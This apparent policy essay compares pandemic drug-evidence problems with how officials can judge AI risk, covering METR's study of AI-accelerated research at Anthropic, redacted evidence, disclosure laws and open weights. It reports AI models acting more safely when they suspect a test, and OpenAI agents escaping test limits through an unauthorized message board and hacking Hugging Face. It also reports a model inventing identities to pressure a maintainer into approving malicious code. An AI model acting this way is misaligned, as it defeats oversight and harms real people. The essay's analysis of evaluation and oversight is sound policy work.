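An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are tests and 20% of those it believes are real work. Suppose also that it believes it is being tested in 90% of evaluations but only 10% of ordinary use.

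- Rate that evaluators measure: (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.9%.
- Rate in ordinary use: (0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 20%) = 18.1%.

Running ten times as many tests would only narrow the confidence interval around 2.9%.

Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test may therefore overstate how much behaviour has improved outside tests, although a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

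Medical researchers have a version of this problem, because people know they are in a trial. Without a placebo, patients may report recovering sooner because they know they are getting a drug, as perhaps happened with ivermectin in PRINCIPLE. The nearest thing to a placebo in AI is a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, and such tests get harder to build as models improve. Developers can also monitor models in real use, as OpenAI does for use within the company. This is a sensible addition, like monitoring a vaccine after authorization, but it is better at catching frequent misbehaviour than a rare disaster.

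Most models probably look safer than they are when they detect signs of a test, so a bad test result deserves more trust than a good one. A model could occasionally look more dangerous than it is, if it takes risks because it treats everything in the test as fake.

### Harms without past cases

The RECOVERY trial produced a result on dexamethasone within three months because researchers could count deaths. AI has never escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so AI researchers have no such cases to count. They also cannot assign some countries to face that risk and others to avoid it. They have to use tests as a stand-in for real outcomes.

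Measures used in place of patient outcomes had a poor record during the pandemic. Hydroxychloroquine looked very effective in swab results, as did ivermectin in cell experiments, but neither drug turned out to reduce deaths among hospital patients. Antibody levels were a more useful guide to boosters, partly because researchers could compare them with real infections. No one has been able to check a test of catastrophic AI risk against the outcome it is meant to predict.

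Smaller incidents do provide some evidence about outcomes. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorized message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee describes the incident and asks the UK's AI minister what reporting rules apply to such events. The following month AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report that Mythos 5, during an AISI test, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

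These incidents changed decisions before any journal had reviewed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, then resumed most of the work about a month later. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. But like the FDA's reports of heart problems in patients taking hydroxychloroquine, incident reports cannot show how often something happens. Developers do know the total number of runs, so a reporting rule could require them to disclose it.

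Researchers can also run randomized trials on narrower questions. In 2025 METR randomly decided, for each task, whether experienced programmers could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Those tools are now long out of date, but the mismatch is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

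### Evidence that developers hold

METR faced that problem again when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If a model helps to build its successor, officials may have less time to respond to each new generation. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the average speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

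Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The published figures leave a lot of room for doubt:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
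| Same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, a doubling means that AI alone raised the speed to about 1.8 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI alone would have raised it to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times. Anthropic had said in the Opus 5.5 system card in September that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's estimate is too uncertain to determine whether that was still true in October.

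Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress,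 based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities.

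METR was in a much better position than *The Lancet*'s referees, who approved the Surgisphere paper without seeing patient data. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. But it had access only because Anthropic allowed it, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even so, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the same report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

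Drug companies also withhold data from outsiders, but the FDA could rerun Pfizer's analysis. Pfizer had a strong incentive to cooperate because it could not sell the vaccine without permission.

American states have started to require disclosure from AI developers, but none of the duties described here gives officials comparable access:

| Law | Main duties for large developers | When |
|---|---|---|
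| California, SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |

The Paypers, a payments news site, described the California and New York rules in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July. A safety framework sets out a company's plans and an incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, so neither would let an official check an estimate like METR's. Audits might, depending on what auditors may see, but they do not start until 2028, and scores on a hard test can rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months. New York's penalties are also light. The Act covers developers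 with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Britain relies more on cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) proposed asking the companies whether the law should require safety testing before release.

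On 27 November, the same committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, responded the same day in a reply with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

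Anthropic has a better reason for withholding data from the public than Pfizer had. Publishing vaccine records would not have made the pandemic worse, but publishing methods for faster AI research could add to the risk that METR was trying to measure. Byrne was right that this does not rule out confidential disclosure, since drug regulators handle trade secrets all the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all, but thought the US Congress should subpoena the company to see the full report.

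In one respect, outsiders can check AI more easily than they could check a vaccine, because anyone with an account can test a released model the same day without asking for patient records. They can't do this with models that a company uses only internally, and METR's estimate of the acceleration depended partly on those models.

### A field that runs on preprints

"Not peer reviewed" was a useful warning in medicine in 2020 because most medical research went through a journal. The label is much less useful to an official assessing AI research, where preprints were already routine. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* examined papers matching the words "AI" and "policy" in the Web of Science, a database of mostly peer-reviewed research. The table gives the share that cited at least one preprint on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research.

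| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| 2019 | 36% | 21% | 20% |
| 2020 | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| 2021 | 44% | 31% | 41% |
| 2023 | 50% | 41% | 45% |
| 2024 | 38% | 38% | 42% |

The study links the growth partly to the pandemic, but this is doubtful for the United States, where the share had reached 36% by 2019 and then fell in 2020. The search probably also caught many engineering papers, because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems, "policy" means the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Researchers also often cite the arXiv copy of a paper that has passed review elsewhere. The figures therefore can't show how much AI policy research depends on unreviewed work, though they do show that a paper's having passed peer review is little indication of whether its sources have.

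System cards are an even clearer case, because developers don't normally submit them to journals at all.

Preprint servers are also struggling with volume. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The cap does not identify the good papers, and with more papers competing for attention, a mistake in any one is likely to last longer. The Elgazzar preprint stayed up for eight months, even though its server received far more public attention than most AI research does.

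When a team releases its code and studies a public model, other AI researchers can often repeat the experiment within days. Doctors who read the RECOVERY preprint had no such check, because nobody could rerun the trial. An official could therefore ask whether anyone has reproduced an AI finding, which is usually more informative than asking whether a journal has accepted it.

### What officials can undo

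Some AI developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Once people have downloaded them, no company or government can recall every copy, even if evaluators later discover a dangerous ability. By contrast, hospitals could stop using hydroxychloroquine as soon as the FDA revoked its authorization, and a company can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own servers.

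Officials can end a delay whenever they choose, but they cannot undo a release of open weights, which is the reverse of the usual position in medicine.

Some pandemic decisions were also irreversible, such as giving someone a vaccine dose, but a dose affects one person, while a released model can be copied without limit. A stronger objection is that delays and restrictions can also do lasting harm. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely without the developer's permission, which is valuable when developers control so much of the evidence. A law against releasing them could also stay in force after the concern behind it has passed. A short delay for testing is therefore much easier to justify on early evidence than a permanent ban.

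### Which differences favour speed

Three features of AI strengthen the case for acting early. Models change fast, which makes slow review less useful. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which makes reassuring results less trustworthy. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, which makes a mistaken release more harmful.

The lack of past cases is mostly a reason for caution about expensive or lasting rules. Officials could see within months that hydroxychloroquine did not save COVID-19 patients' lives. But if they impose a costly rule to prevent an AI catastrophe and none occurs, they may never learn whether the rule worked or the danger was overstated. A reporting duty is easier to judge, because officials can check whether it produces useful reports.

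Withheld evidence is harder to classify. A government should hesitate to impose heavy restrictions based on findings it can't check. But if it does nothing whenever a developer withholds evidence, developers have a reason to withhold more. It can avoid both problems by getting the evidence first, which is a light burden compared with almost any restriction. Byrne's request would burden Anthropic very little if the committee kept the report confidential, and no one would have to decide yet whether METR's estimate was right.
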